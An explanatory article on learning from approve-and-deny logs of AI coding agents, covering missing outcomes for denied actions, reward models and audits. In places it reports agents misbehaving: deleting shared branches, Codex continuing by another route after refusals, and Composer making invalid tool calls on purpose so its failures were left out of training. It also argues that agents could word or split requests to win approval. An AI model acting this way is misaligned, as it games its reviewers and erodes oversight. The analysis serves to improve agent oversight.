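# Learning from human approve and deny logs when denied actions are never observed

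## What an approval log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or installing software. Many agents work behind an approval gate, where a reviewer approves or denies each action the agent proposes, and only approved actions run. An approval log records each proposed action, the reviewer's decision, and the outcome if the action ran. Because the log pairs each action with a judgement about it, developers can use it to train an automated approval rule or a reward model, which scores actions to help train or steer an agent.

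An approval log can record the results of approved actions, but not what denied actions would have done, because they were never carried out. Banks and courts have the same gap in their records, and most of the theory for dealing with it comes from research on loans and bail.

### The gate and its log

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because Anthropic has published how its approval gate works and what the log contains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original arrangement, in which the agent asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. It also gives examples of agents' mistakes. When one user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Agents also mistake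 resources that other people depend on for private test copies.

A program now often decides whether to approve an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have sent actions to an automated classifier, falling back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Whether a person or a program decides, only approved actions produce results for the log to record.

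Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the manual for exporting Claude Code's activity records, lists two relevant kinds of entry. A "tool decision" entry records the tool, the verdict and the verdict's source whenever a person or a rule accepts or rejects a proposed action. A "tool result" entry records success, duration and errors when an action finishes, so a rejected action never gets one.

Some of the fields are less informative than they look:

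- The text of the command appears only if an administrator has switched on a detailed-logging option. Without it, a rejected shell command is just "Bash, reject".
- A rejection can mean that the user chose "No", that the user closed the prompt without answering, or that a saved rule matched. Before version 2.1.216, some technical failures of the prompt also went down as user rejections.
- The success field tells whether the tool ran properly. A deletion that wipes a colleague's data would normally count as a success.

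So even for approved actions, somebody has to find out about the harm and attach it to the log afterwards.

### Notation

X denotes everything the log records about an action before the decision, such as the tool, the command and the user. A denotes the decision, which is 1 for approval and 0 for denial. Y denotes the outcome, which is 1 if the action does harm when it runs and 0 if it does no harm. The log contains X and A for every request, but Y only when A = 1.

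Y is also defined for denied actions, as what would have happened had the action run. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the same definition for loans, where Y is whether a borrower would default if the lender granted the loan. A denied action has no effect, so the consequence of the denial itself doesn't need to be estimated. The notation assumes that the outcome depends on whether this action ran, and not on who approved it or what happened to other requests. The assumption about other requests is less plausible for agents. Claude Code's classifier sends each denial back to the agent with a reason, and the agent then looks for another approach, so one denial shapes the next proposal.

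### Why ordinary missing data is a poor guide

In many datasets, values go missing for reasons that have little to do with what anyone expects them to be, as when a clinic never gets round to measuring a healthy young man's blood pressure. An approval log lacks the outcomes of denied actions because the reviewer predicted those outcomes would be harmful and denied the actions for that reason.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, drew two consequences from this. First, a model trained only on cases with outcomes estimates P(Y | X, A = 1), the chance of harm among actions with features X *that a reviewer approved*, but a developer usually wants P(Y | X), the chance of harm among all actions with those features. Second, if people confidently reject a whole class of cases, no member of that class ever gets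 an outcome, so any prediction for it is extrapolation. Their example is New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

The problem's name also comes from research on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) pointed out that a court observes whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and called such data selectively labelled. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied the medical version, where only tested patients have test results, and listed hiring, tax auditing and wildlife protection as other examples.

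Lenders faced this problem of unobserved outcomes earlier. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses the files of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. The bank knows that 169 of those 4,000 borrowers defaulted. It doesn't know how many of the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted, though they are the people it most needs to understand if it wants to lend more widely.

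One lender could measure how misleading accepted cases can be. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German firm that had granted some small loans without scoring the applicants. The default rate in that unscored sample was 1.7 times the rate among customers accepted in the usual way.

### An invented log of 10,000 requests

Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 requests. Of these, 8,800 are routine commands. The reviewer approves all of them, and 9 do harm. Another 200 are installs from an unfamiliar package source. The reviewer denies all of them, though only 2 would have done harm. The remaining 1,000 are deletions. Half target scratch data, where 2% are harmful and the reviewer approves 90%. The other half target shared data, where 40% are harmful and the reviewer approves 10%.

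The reviewer can see which kind of data a deletion would remove, perhaps by recognising the directory, but the log records both halves only as "deletion". We also assume that the reviewer has no other information about whether a deletion is harmful, so within each half, approved and denied deletions are equally likely to be harmful.

| Kind of request | Approved | Harmful among approved | Denied | Would have been harmful among denied |
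|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 8,800 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs, unfamiliar source | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Deletions of scratch data | 450 | 9 | 50 | 1 |
| Deletions of shared data | 50 | 20 | 450 | 180 |
| All requests | 9,300 | 38 | 700 | 183 |

The log omits the last column and merges the two deletion rows into one. Of the 500 approved deletions, 9 + 20 = 29 did harm, or 5.8%. Of the 500 denied deletions, 1 + 180 = 181 would have done harm, or 36.2%. The true harm rate across all 1,000 deletions is therefore 21%.

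A model that learns from outcomes alone will therefore estimate the risk of a deletion at 5.8%, while the risk of a deletion the agent proposes is 21%, or 3.6 times as high. This gap is wider than Kreditech's but of the same kind. The model's estimate is correct for the deletions that remain after a competent reviewer has removed most of the dangerous ones, but a developer would be wrong to use it to decide whether the reviewer is still needed.

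### Three ways for an outcome to go missing

Whether anyone can correct the 5.8% depends on why the other outcomes are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes them for loans, in a form that applies directly to agent actions.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if every request has the same chance of approval: P(A | X, Y) = P(A). This would happen if a server fault cancelled a random tenth of an agent's requests. The remaining requests would be a fair sample of the full set, and the analyst could ignore the cancelled ones. No sensible approval gate meets this condition, because it would have to approve requests at random.

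Outcomes are *missing at random* if approval is independent of the outcome given the recorded features: P(A | X, Y) = P(A | X). Despite the name, approvals can depend on those features in a highly systematic way. For example, a reviewer might read only the command text, which the log keeps in full, and approve most commands that touch one file but few that touch a hundred. Approved commands will then be safer on the whole than denied ones. But among commands with the same text, approved and denied ones are equally safe on average, so the approved ones can stand in for the denied.

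Outcomes are *missing not at random* if approval still depends on the outcome after accounting for everything recorded, that is, if P(A | X, Y) ≠ P(A | X). This is true of the deletions, which all look the same in the log. The reviewer approved half of them overall, but approved 471 of the 790 harmless ones (60%) and only 29 of the 210 harmful ones (14%), so the reviewer was using information that the log doesn't contain.

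Recording each request's target in the log would solve the problem. The analyst would find 2% harm among approved scratch deletions and 40% among approved shared ones, apply each rate to all 500 requests of its kind, and get an overall rate of 21%. Whether outcomes are "missing at random" therefore depends on what the engineers chose to log as well as on how the reviewer decides.

Kozodoi and colleagues describe lending cases that resemble gaps in approval logs. In one, a loan officer overrides the scoring model because of a court judgment that is not among the model's inputs. Similarly, a reviewer might deny a harmless-looking command because a product launch is an hour away, a reason the log doesn't include. They also mention features that a lender used in the past but may no longer use, for example because of privacy rules. A Claude Code log without the detailed-logging option lacks such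 information from the start, because it includes the tool's name but not the full command the user judged.

Outcomes can be missing at random even when the reviewer tries to block dangerous actions. By the definition above, it depends on whether the decision used information that the record lacks. *The price of a weak shadow variable* describes the German bank's missing outcomes as nonignorable by construction, on the ground that the bank turned down the applicants it thought most likely to default. That is not enough. The bank decided with a scorecard built from 13 characteristics, and if the analyst had all 13 and nothing else entered the decision, the outcomes would be missing at random.

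D'Amour notes that people often act on information that nobody records, while the inputs to an AI system acting alone are usually known exactly. If an automated gate uses a classifier that decides from a fixed set of inputs, and the log stores all of those inputs and the classifier's version, the missing-at-random assumption is reasonable. Anthropic has since given its classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it holds uncommitted work, and a log without those facts would omit part of the basis for the decision.

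With a human reviewer, the missing-at-random assumption has to be justified by argument. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, stress that no test on the dataset can settle it, because the test would need the missing values. They give body weight in medical records as a case where the assumption is doubtful. Among patients whose records are otherwise alike, a doctor is more likely to weigh those who look overweight and record the result. A reviewer who recognises a shared directory by its name likewise decides using knowledge that is not in the log.

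The term "missing at random" is also ambiguous. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that some authors apply it only to the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, and others to every pattern that could have occurred. If the reviewer happened to approve everything in a given week, the data are missing at random in the narrower sense because nothing is missing, but they may not be in the broader sense, because the reviewer would have denied a suspicious command had one come up. The formulas above use the broader sense, which is safer for anyone who means to use the log on future requests.

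### Propensity and overlap

The *propensity* of an action is the probability that an action with the same recorded features is approved, e(X) = P(A = 1 | X). In the invented log, it is 1 for routine commands, 0 for installs from the unfamiliar source, and 0.5 for deletions. If the log also recorded the target of each deletion, the propensity would be 0.9 for some deletions and 0.1 for others.

*Overlap* is the condition that e(X) is above zero for every kind of action, so that each kind has some chance of yielding an outcome. Strict overlap requires e(X) to stay above some fixed positive number, because a kind of action approved once in ten thousand times yields very little data to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both strict overlap and missing at random to derive a single answer from the observed outcomes instead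 of a range.

Either condition, overlap or missing at random, can hold while the other fails. The deletions have plenty of overlap, with 500 approvals, but their outcomes are not missing at random. The installs have no overlap, because the reviewer denies all of them, harmful or harmless. Their outcomes are missing at random, since a denial gives no information about the outcome beyond the recorded features, but there are no approved installs to learn from. Recording more about each install would not help, whereas one extra column was enough to fix the problem with the deletions.

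Without such a column or further assumptions, the log cannot show how many of the denied actions were harmful. Balachandar and colleagues note that in medicine, all or none of the untested patients could have the disease. Likewise, the true rate of harm for the deletions could be anywhere from 2.9%, if every denied deletion was harmless, to 52.9%, if every one was harmful.

### Wrong approvals can show themselves, wrong denials cannot

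In hindsight, the reviewer in the example made 38 wrong approvals (actions that did harm) and 517 wrong denials (actions that would have done no harm). Many of the 517 denials were sound at the time, since it is reasonable to refuse a deletion with a 40% chance of destroying shared data. The denials of installs are harder to defend. Installs would do harm 1% of the time, half the rate of the scratch deletions that the reviewer nearly always approves. Unless a bad package does far more damage than a bad deletion, the reviewer has misjudged them.

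Any of the 38 wrong approvals can be discovered if someone notices the harm and connects it to the action. The 517 wrong denials can't be discovered this way because the denied actions never ran. Anthropic keeps an internal list of incidents for this purpose, including one in which an engineer's access token was uploaded to a computing cluster. The company also had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, to look for harm in ordinary use. If nobody notices the harm, the log records the action as a success and the approval looks correct.

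The same asymmetry limits what anyone can check about a new rule. D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the automated system was right to reject applications that the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applications that the officers had rejected. In the invented log, a proposal to deny all deletions is easy to assess on the requests that the reviewer approved. It would have prevented 29 harms and blocked 471 harmless deletions. The log has no outcomes for assessing a proposal to start approving installs.

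Wrong approvals and wrong denials also harm different people. In lending, a bad loan hurts the lender, who keeps the accounts, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. When an agent deletes a database, the owner has good reason to complain, and the complaint leads back to an approval. A wrongly denied install inconveniences the user, and the agent often finds another way to finish the task. The log entry would be the same if the package had been malicious.

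## Choosing what the model should learn from approvals and denials

A developer can use an approval log to predict what the reviewer would decide, to predict whether an action would do harm, or to look for a better approval rule. These aims need different data, and a model built for one can be badly wrong when used for another.

### Decisions, outcomes and the value of a rule

The simplest target is the reviewer's decision. The model estimates P(A = 1 | X), the propensity defined above, which is the probability that this reviewer would approve this request. Every request in the log has a decision, so this target has no missing data. It may be enough if the aim is only to stop asking users about things they always allow.

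To predict whether an action would do harm, a developer needs to estimate its outcome if run, P(Y = 1 | X), but those outcomes are missing for denied actions.

The remaining target is the value of an approval rule, meaning how much good and harm would follow if the rule decided every request. That takes a judgement about costs as well as predictions. Let d(X) be 1 if the rule approves and 0 if it denies. Suppose a harmless action is worth b when it runs, a harmful one costs c, and a denied one is worth nothing. Then

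V(d) = E[ d(X) × ( b(1 − Y) − cY ) ]

and the best rule that sees only X approves an action when P(Y = 1 | X) is below b / (b + c). With b = 1 and c = 10, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%.

In the invented log of 10,000 requests, a developer who knew the true harm rate of each kind of request would approve the routine commands and installs and deny the deletions, for a total value of 8,879. A developer who assumed that the 5.8% harm rate among approved deletions applied to all deletions would approve those too, and the total would fall to 7,569.

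The human reviewer scores 8,882, slightly better than the rule built on the true harm rates, because only the reviewer can tell scratch data from shared data. So even an accurate model of harm may not outperform the reviewer. Leaving the deletions to the reviewer and approving the installs automatically would score 9,060, better than both.

### Reward models trained on decisions

The usual way to train a model on yes-or-no labels is to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the log:

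−[ A log r(X) + (1 − A) log(1 − r(X)) ]

Here r(X) is the model's score, between 0 and 1. The score that minimises this loss is P(A = 1 | X), so a reward model trained on decisions learns the propensity, even if its developers call the score "safety" or "quality".

| Kind of request | Score from a model of decisions | Harm rate from a model of approved outcomes | True harm rate if all ran |
|---|---|---|---|
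| Routine commands | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Deletions | 0.5 | 5.8% | 21% |
| Installs, unfamiliar source | 0 | no data | 1% |

The model of decisions ranks deletions above installs, though a deletion is 21 times as likely to do harm. If an agent could fix a broken package either by installing a fresh copy or by deleting the old one and rebuilding it, using this model as the reward model would steer the agent towards the deletion.

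The model of outcomes, by contrast, underrates deletions and has no examples of installs. A neural network would still produce a number for an install, based on the approved actions the install most resembles. That number would happen to be low if those actions were routine commands, but too high if they were deletions. The log contains no install outcomes to check the number against.

Adding features to a model that predicts approvals and denials can make it a worse guide to harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, studied the same problem in risk scores that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. Police arrest people more often for the same behaviour in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest, but can worsen its predictions of crime. The paper proves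 that this must happen when the model is linear in the added feature and, after accounting for the other features, the feature's correlations with the stand-in and the true outcome have opposite signs.

The installs meet that condition. Among the 1,200 requests that aren't routine commands, installs are denied more often than deletions (100% against 50%) and are less often harmful (1% against 21%). If a developer reads the predicted chance of denial as the chance of harm, the mean squared error is 0.37 when the model can distinguish installs from deletions and 0.31 when it can't.

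### What a denial can mean

Reviewers also deny actions they don't think are dangerous, which makes their decisions a worse stand-in for harm. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and prefers to do the deletion by hand even when the reason is good, which the log would record in the same way as any other denial.

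| Reason for the denial | What a model can learn from it | What the log has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous: the reviewer expects damage | The reviewer's estimate of harm | The damage the reviewer expects, the target of the action, whether anyone could undo it |
| Unwanted: the action is outside the task, or the user prefers another way | What the user wants, but not whether the action is harmful | The user's instructions, and whether the refusal covers one action or a whole approach |
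| Unclear: the reviewer can't tell what the action would do | How to explain a request | The exact text on the reviewer's screen, plus any question and answer that followed |
| Badly timed: the action would be fine later | When to ask | The time, what else was running, whether the reviewer later approved the same action |

The entry about a whole approach matters because agents look for another route after a denial. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new route was consistent with the refusals. The new route may be fine if the user meant "don't read this file", but it may be what they refused if they meant "don't do anything that needs my password".

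Unclear requests are also hard to tell apart from requests that lack permission. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, includes a 20-case control experiment that varies whether the agent has permission and whether it has a fact it needs. Accuracy was about 90% when permission was present and 80% when it was absent. The second figure drops to 65% under stricter scoring, which gives no credit for an information request that also asks for permission. If an agent asks both questions at once, a bare "no" could be the answer to either. The benchmark also includes a third reply, approval with a modification. A log that keeps the modified version records what the user wanted instead.

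A permission prompt could collect reasons with a few buttons under "Deny", though people in a hurry would probably press the closest one. Approvals are ambiguous too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 21% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. At a minimum, a log should separate a click on one request from a saved rule or a blanket approval.

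### Predicting what users will permit

Some researchers have deliberately trained models to predict the user's decision. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 205 people scenarios in which a personal assistant asked to pass their data to a tool, such as a travel booking service. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. The researchers then built a predictor that combines a language model, which reads the user's earlier choices, with a method that uses the decisions of people who chose similarly.

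The predictor matched users' choices 85.1% of the time. It matched 94.4% when it was highly confident, but that was only 25.9% of requests. Without the user's own history, accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier queries raised it by 10.8 points.

The test data contained 5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals, so a program that always shared would have scored 69.3%, better than the predictor without history. The researchers left out one-off answers, which made up more than half of all responses, so the scores apply to cases where users were willing to set a standing rule. In those cases, the full predictor would still have shared 15.2% of the data that users had said never to share.

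The study measures agreement with users, not safety. Almost all participants (97%) agreed at least once to share data that the task didn't need. When they mistakenly thought that unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A perfectly accurate predictor would reproduce all of this over-sharing. The scenarios were also imaginary, so no data was actually sent and there was no harm to predict.

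Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, distinguished what the task authorised from what the user preferred. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for. One group approved every action by hand. A second had a model that approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

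People who reviewed each action blocked 60% of the overreach, those helped by the model blocked 54%, and those who wrote their own rules blocked 40%. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and the people who reviewed each action was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rule-writers and the model's group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions.

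The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision to them later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a participant had approved 133. Participants' earlier preferences also did not reliably predict what they approved. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked them how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, an overreach action that a participant had marked "never" came up as a prompt under an "ask" rule, and the participant approved it in 24.

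In the model's group, the model correctly sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Retraining the model on these decisions would teach it to stop flagging actions that it was right to flag. Nothing was at stake in the simulation, and people may be more careful with their own money. But retraining would have the same effect with any log in which reviewers often approve what a good filter sends them.

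### Learned blockers

The idea of training a program to take over a human's veto predates today's agents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried it on programs learning to play Atari games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A person watched the game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the program. It also recorded each situation and action, and whether the person had blocked the action.

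The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those labels. They set its threshold low so that it would err towards blocking, and let it replace the person for the rest of the training. In *Pong* and *Space Invaders* there were no catastrophes. In *Road Runner* the Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame with no oversight to 0.0001, but the player kept finding situations that the Blocker misjudged.

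The Blocker learned to predict the overseer's decisions rather than the outcomes of actions, and this worked because the decisions closely matched the outcomes. Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophic action as one the overseer finds unacceptable, and they chose catastrophes that a person can foresee and prevent at the last moment. The overseers were two of the researchers, who knew exactly which events counted as catastrophes. A developer reviewing a shell command has no such definition and often can't foresee the consequences.

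The experiment also tested a version in which the player lost points for a catastrophe but was not blocked from causing one. The player never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In *Pong*, once it had learned to avoid the danger zone, it saw no new examples of the penalty, so it forgot, drifted back in and had to learn again. Training an agent on denials is therefore not a reason to remove the gate.

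Later work changed which part of the system learns from the veto, and how. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a second program that has learned the task from human demonstrations. *RLIF* (2023) dropped the separate reward and trains the agent by treating the moment an expert steps in as a negative reward. It doesn't assume that the expert's correction is good, but it still assumes that experts step in for good reasons, since the agent will avoid anything that makes a supervisor nervous, even if it is safe.

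Recent robotics research has also moved away from blockers that stay fixed after training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent that decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control. The agent keeps learning alongside the robot, with a human as the last safeguard. This addresses the weakness in *Road Runner*, where the Blocker stayed fixed as the player changed.

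### Training the agent on the log

A developer can also train the agent directly, without the separate reviewer model. Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it proposes, and the agent policy π(a | s) is the probability that it proposes a in situation s. X then includes both s and a.

The easiest method is to imitate approved actions and throw the rest away. The loss is

L = −Σ A log π(a | s)

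summed over the log, so denied actions, with A = 0, contribute nothing. With enough data, the policy that minimises it is proportional to π_old(a | s) × e(s, a), where π_old is the policy that produced the log and e is the propensity. In other words, training multiplies the old habits by the approval rate. If the old agent met broken packages half the time with an install and half the time with a deletion, the new one will propose only deletions. It will also imitate the 29 approved deletions that did harm, unless somebody finds those and takes them out.

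Discarding known failures gives measurably worse results. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained a small language model to sort bank customers' messages by topic, choosing from ten topics each time. The log recorded the topic the starting model had picked and whether it was right, but not the correct answer when it was wrong. Yuan trained one version only on the correct picks and another on all the picks, right and wrong, with the loss (r − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the logged pick and r is 1 if the pick was right and 0 if not.

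After 5,000 logged picks, the version trained without failures was right 90.5% of the time and the version trained with them 93.1%, a difference of 2.6 points. A model trained on every correct answer reached 94.6%. On a harder task, labelling the emotion in a message, the starting model was wrong more than half the time, and discarding its failures lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, though that figure comes from a single training run. Discarding failures also made the model overconfident. When each version acted only on banking answers it considered at least 95% likely to be right, about 6% were wrong for the version trained without failures, against 1.4% for the version trained with them. However, the version trained with failures answered fewer messages, 74% against 92%.

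In an approval log, the equivalents of Yuan's failures are the 38 approved actions that did harm. Denials have no equivalent, because Yuan's log had a verified result for every pick. Yuan's starting model also chose partly at random, so every topic had some chance of coming up. Yuan notes that the method does not constrain options that the logging model never takes, and this applies to the installs.

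The second way to train an agent is to keep the denials and give them a reward of their own. Policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely and punished ones less likely, use a loss of the form

L = −Σ R log π(a | s)

with R = 1 for an approval and R = 0 or R = −λ for a denial. If R is 0, the denied terms vanish and the loss on a fixed log is exactly the imitation loss above. The difference appears when the agent keeps making new proposals and the developer keeps retraining it. Each round multiplies by the approval rate again, until the agent proposes little except whatever reviewers approve most often.

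A negative reward matters most when the agent is allowed to propose nothing, for a reward of 0. Proposing an action then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of approval is above λ / (1 + λ). The code editor Cursor uses this logic for its autocomplete feature, Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives an example with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, which makes a suggestion worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With negative rewards on a fixed log, the loss keeps falling as the probability of a denied action approaches zero, so training can push that probability down without limit unless the developer adds a constraint. Negative rewards also penalize all denied actions equally, whether the action was a harmless install or the deletion of a shared database.

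Rewarding outcomes instead of decisions would avoid that, but a denied action has no outcome to reward. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study a setting where rewards are missing because labels are expensive. They replace each unknown reward with zero or the lowest possible reward and then train as usual, which is a common shortcut in reinforcement learning. In an approval log, the same shortcut would treat every denied action as bad.

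The third way is to pair a denied action with the alternative that the reviewer approved afterwards, and train on the comparison:

L = −log σ( r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻) )

Here a⁺ is the approved action, a⁻ is the denied one, and r is the score given to each. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The score can come from a reward model. Some methods instead use a multiple of log( π(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ) as the score, which trains the agent without a separate reward model.

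Pairing a denied action with the one the reviewer later approved holds the task fixed, so a reviewer who is strict about everything distorts the data less. But the reviewer judges the second action after already denying the first, and may by then be more tired or better informed. The approved action may also be riskier than the one it replaced. If the reviewer denies an install and then approves a deletion and rebuild, the agent learns from the pair to prefer deletions, which is the same error as before. Denials also drop out of the data when the user gives up or does the job by hand, because there is no approved action to pair them with. When the reviewer modifies an action before approving it, the original and modified versions make a cleaner pair, because the same person judged both in the same situation.

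### Requests that look approvable

When all of these methods use decisions as labels, they reward the agent for approval. A reviewer judges a request by its description and a guess about its effects. An agent can therefore earn more approvals, and receive the same training signal, whether it proposes better actions, describes the same actions more reassuringly, splits a large change into small harmless-looking ones, or avoids the events that count against it.

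Cursor's products show both intended and unintended effects of training on users' responses. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that when training Composer, the company's coding agent, they originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because those failures were then left out of training. The developers fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

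Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so no single case looked wrong. The developers noticed because the share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and they changed the reward. Composer's rewards came from how users responded to its work, not from permission prompts, so this isn't direct evidence that an agent would make a permission request look better than it is. But an agent has the same opportunity wherever it is rewarded for a person's reaction and can choose what the person reacts to.

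In Yan's experiment, among participants who had to approve or deny each action themselves, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Neither action was part of the task. An agent trained on these decisions would stop posting publicly but keep making the phone calls, so its approval rate would rise even though it was still acting outside the task.

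## Finding the kinds of action that were never approved

Before training a model on an approval log, a developer should find out which kinds of action have no recorded outcomes. This mostly requires counting the approvals for each kind, since every request in the log has a decision.

### The audit

1. Group the requests by features recorded before the decision, such as the type of command, its target and whether it uses the network.
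2. In each group, count the requests, the approvals, and the approved actions whose outcome somebody checked.
3. Divide approvals by requests to estimate the group's propensity.
4. Mark every group with no approvals, and every group with too few checked outcomes to support a decision.

How many approved actions are too few depends on the harm rate the developer can accept, such as the cut-off of 1/11 calculated earlier. If n approved actions all turned out harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 1/11 once (10/11)ⁿ is under 0.05, which takes 32 actions. After only five harmless actions, the harm rate could still be as high as 45% at the same confidence level.

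In the invented log of 10,000 requests, the audit marks installs, which have 200 requests and no approvals. It doesn't mark deletions, because 500 of them were approved, even though their observed harm rate of 5.8% is far below the true rate.

The results depend on how the developer groups the requests. If all 10,000 are shell commands and the developer groups them by tool name, they form a single group with 93% approval, which hides the installs. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the environment, so a tool name is too coarse. Grouping by exact command text is too fine, because many commands occur only once, so their estimated propensity is always 0 or 1.

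To get around this, De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the human decision from all the recorded features, and flag cases where the predicted chance of observing an outcome is below 5%. A developer can test the model on held-out requests, then read the flagged requests to see what they have in common.

The audit is worth doing even when the overall approval rate is high. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but the other 3% could include every request of a particular kind.

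### Why a longer log doesn't help

A group with n requests and propensity e yields about n × e observed outcomes. If e is zero, it yields none, however large n is. A log ten times as long as the invented one would contain 2,000 denied installs and still no install outcomes.

The log would look the same whether every install in it was harmless or every one was malicious, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the log. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) has a parallel result for search systems that select a pool of candidate documents. Labels on the documents in the pool put no limit on how many relevant documents the system could have left out.

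A model's estimate of the risk of installs can still look precise. Suppose a logistic regression has one indicator for deletions and another for installs, plus the usual small penalty on large coefficients. No install appears in the training data, so the install coefficient stays at zero and the model gives installs the same risk as routine commands, 9 in 8,800 or 0.10%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.05% to 0.19%, though the true rate for installs is 1%. With ten times the data, the interval narrows to about 0.08% to 0.13% around the same wrong estimate.

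Testing on held-out outcomes doesn't expose the error, because they all come from approved actions. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed this with records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Unlike at an approval gate, the cases without outcomes there are the ones people thought safe. In one experiment, the researchers altered the data so that every report the workers were not very likely to investigate was low-risk and had no recorded outcome. A model trained on the investigated reports overestimated the risk of the others, but its poor performance showed up only when the test set included them.

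With the unaltered data, the model's predictions matched the workers' judgment that the reports they confidently screened out were low-risk. Extrapolation can be right, but we can't tell from the investigated reports alone whether it is.

More data also has limits where approvals are common. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) simulated populations in which every group had at least a 20% chance of being observed, but hidden outcomes could differ from observed ones. Going from 1,000 records to 100,000 cut the average width of the interval for a model's risk from 0.614 to 0.147. The part of that width due to hidden outcomes, 0.095, didn't shrink, and the same limit applies to the deletions.

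### Why overlap usually fails

Standard corrections for sample selection give extra weight to observed cases that resemble missing ones. The weight is usually 1/e(X), where e(X) is the probability of observing a case with features X. If a survey reaches only one in ten young people, the analyst counts each young respondent ten times. This fails if the survey reaches no young people. Similarly, a kind of action that was never approved has no observed cases to weight, and the weight would be 1/0.

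De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that these corrections will usually fail when labels are selective, even if the record contains everything the decision-maker knew. Because reviewers decide by predicting the outcome, they make the same decision every time on the cases that are easiest to predict, so consistent reviewers leave larger gaps in the data than erratic ones.

Better logging can make overlap worse. Recording the target of each deletion would correct the estimated harm rate, but it would leave deletions of shared data with a propensity of only 0.1. If an automated gate always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, and the log stores all those inputs, every propensity is exactly 0 or 1. The log then has no outcomes for any action with the same inputs as a denied one.

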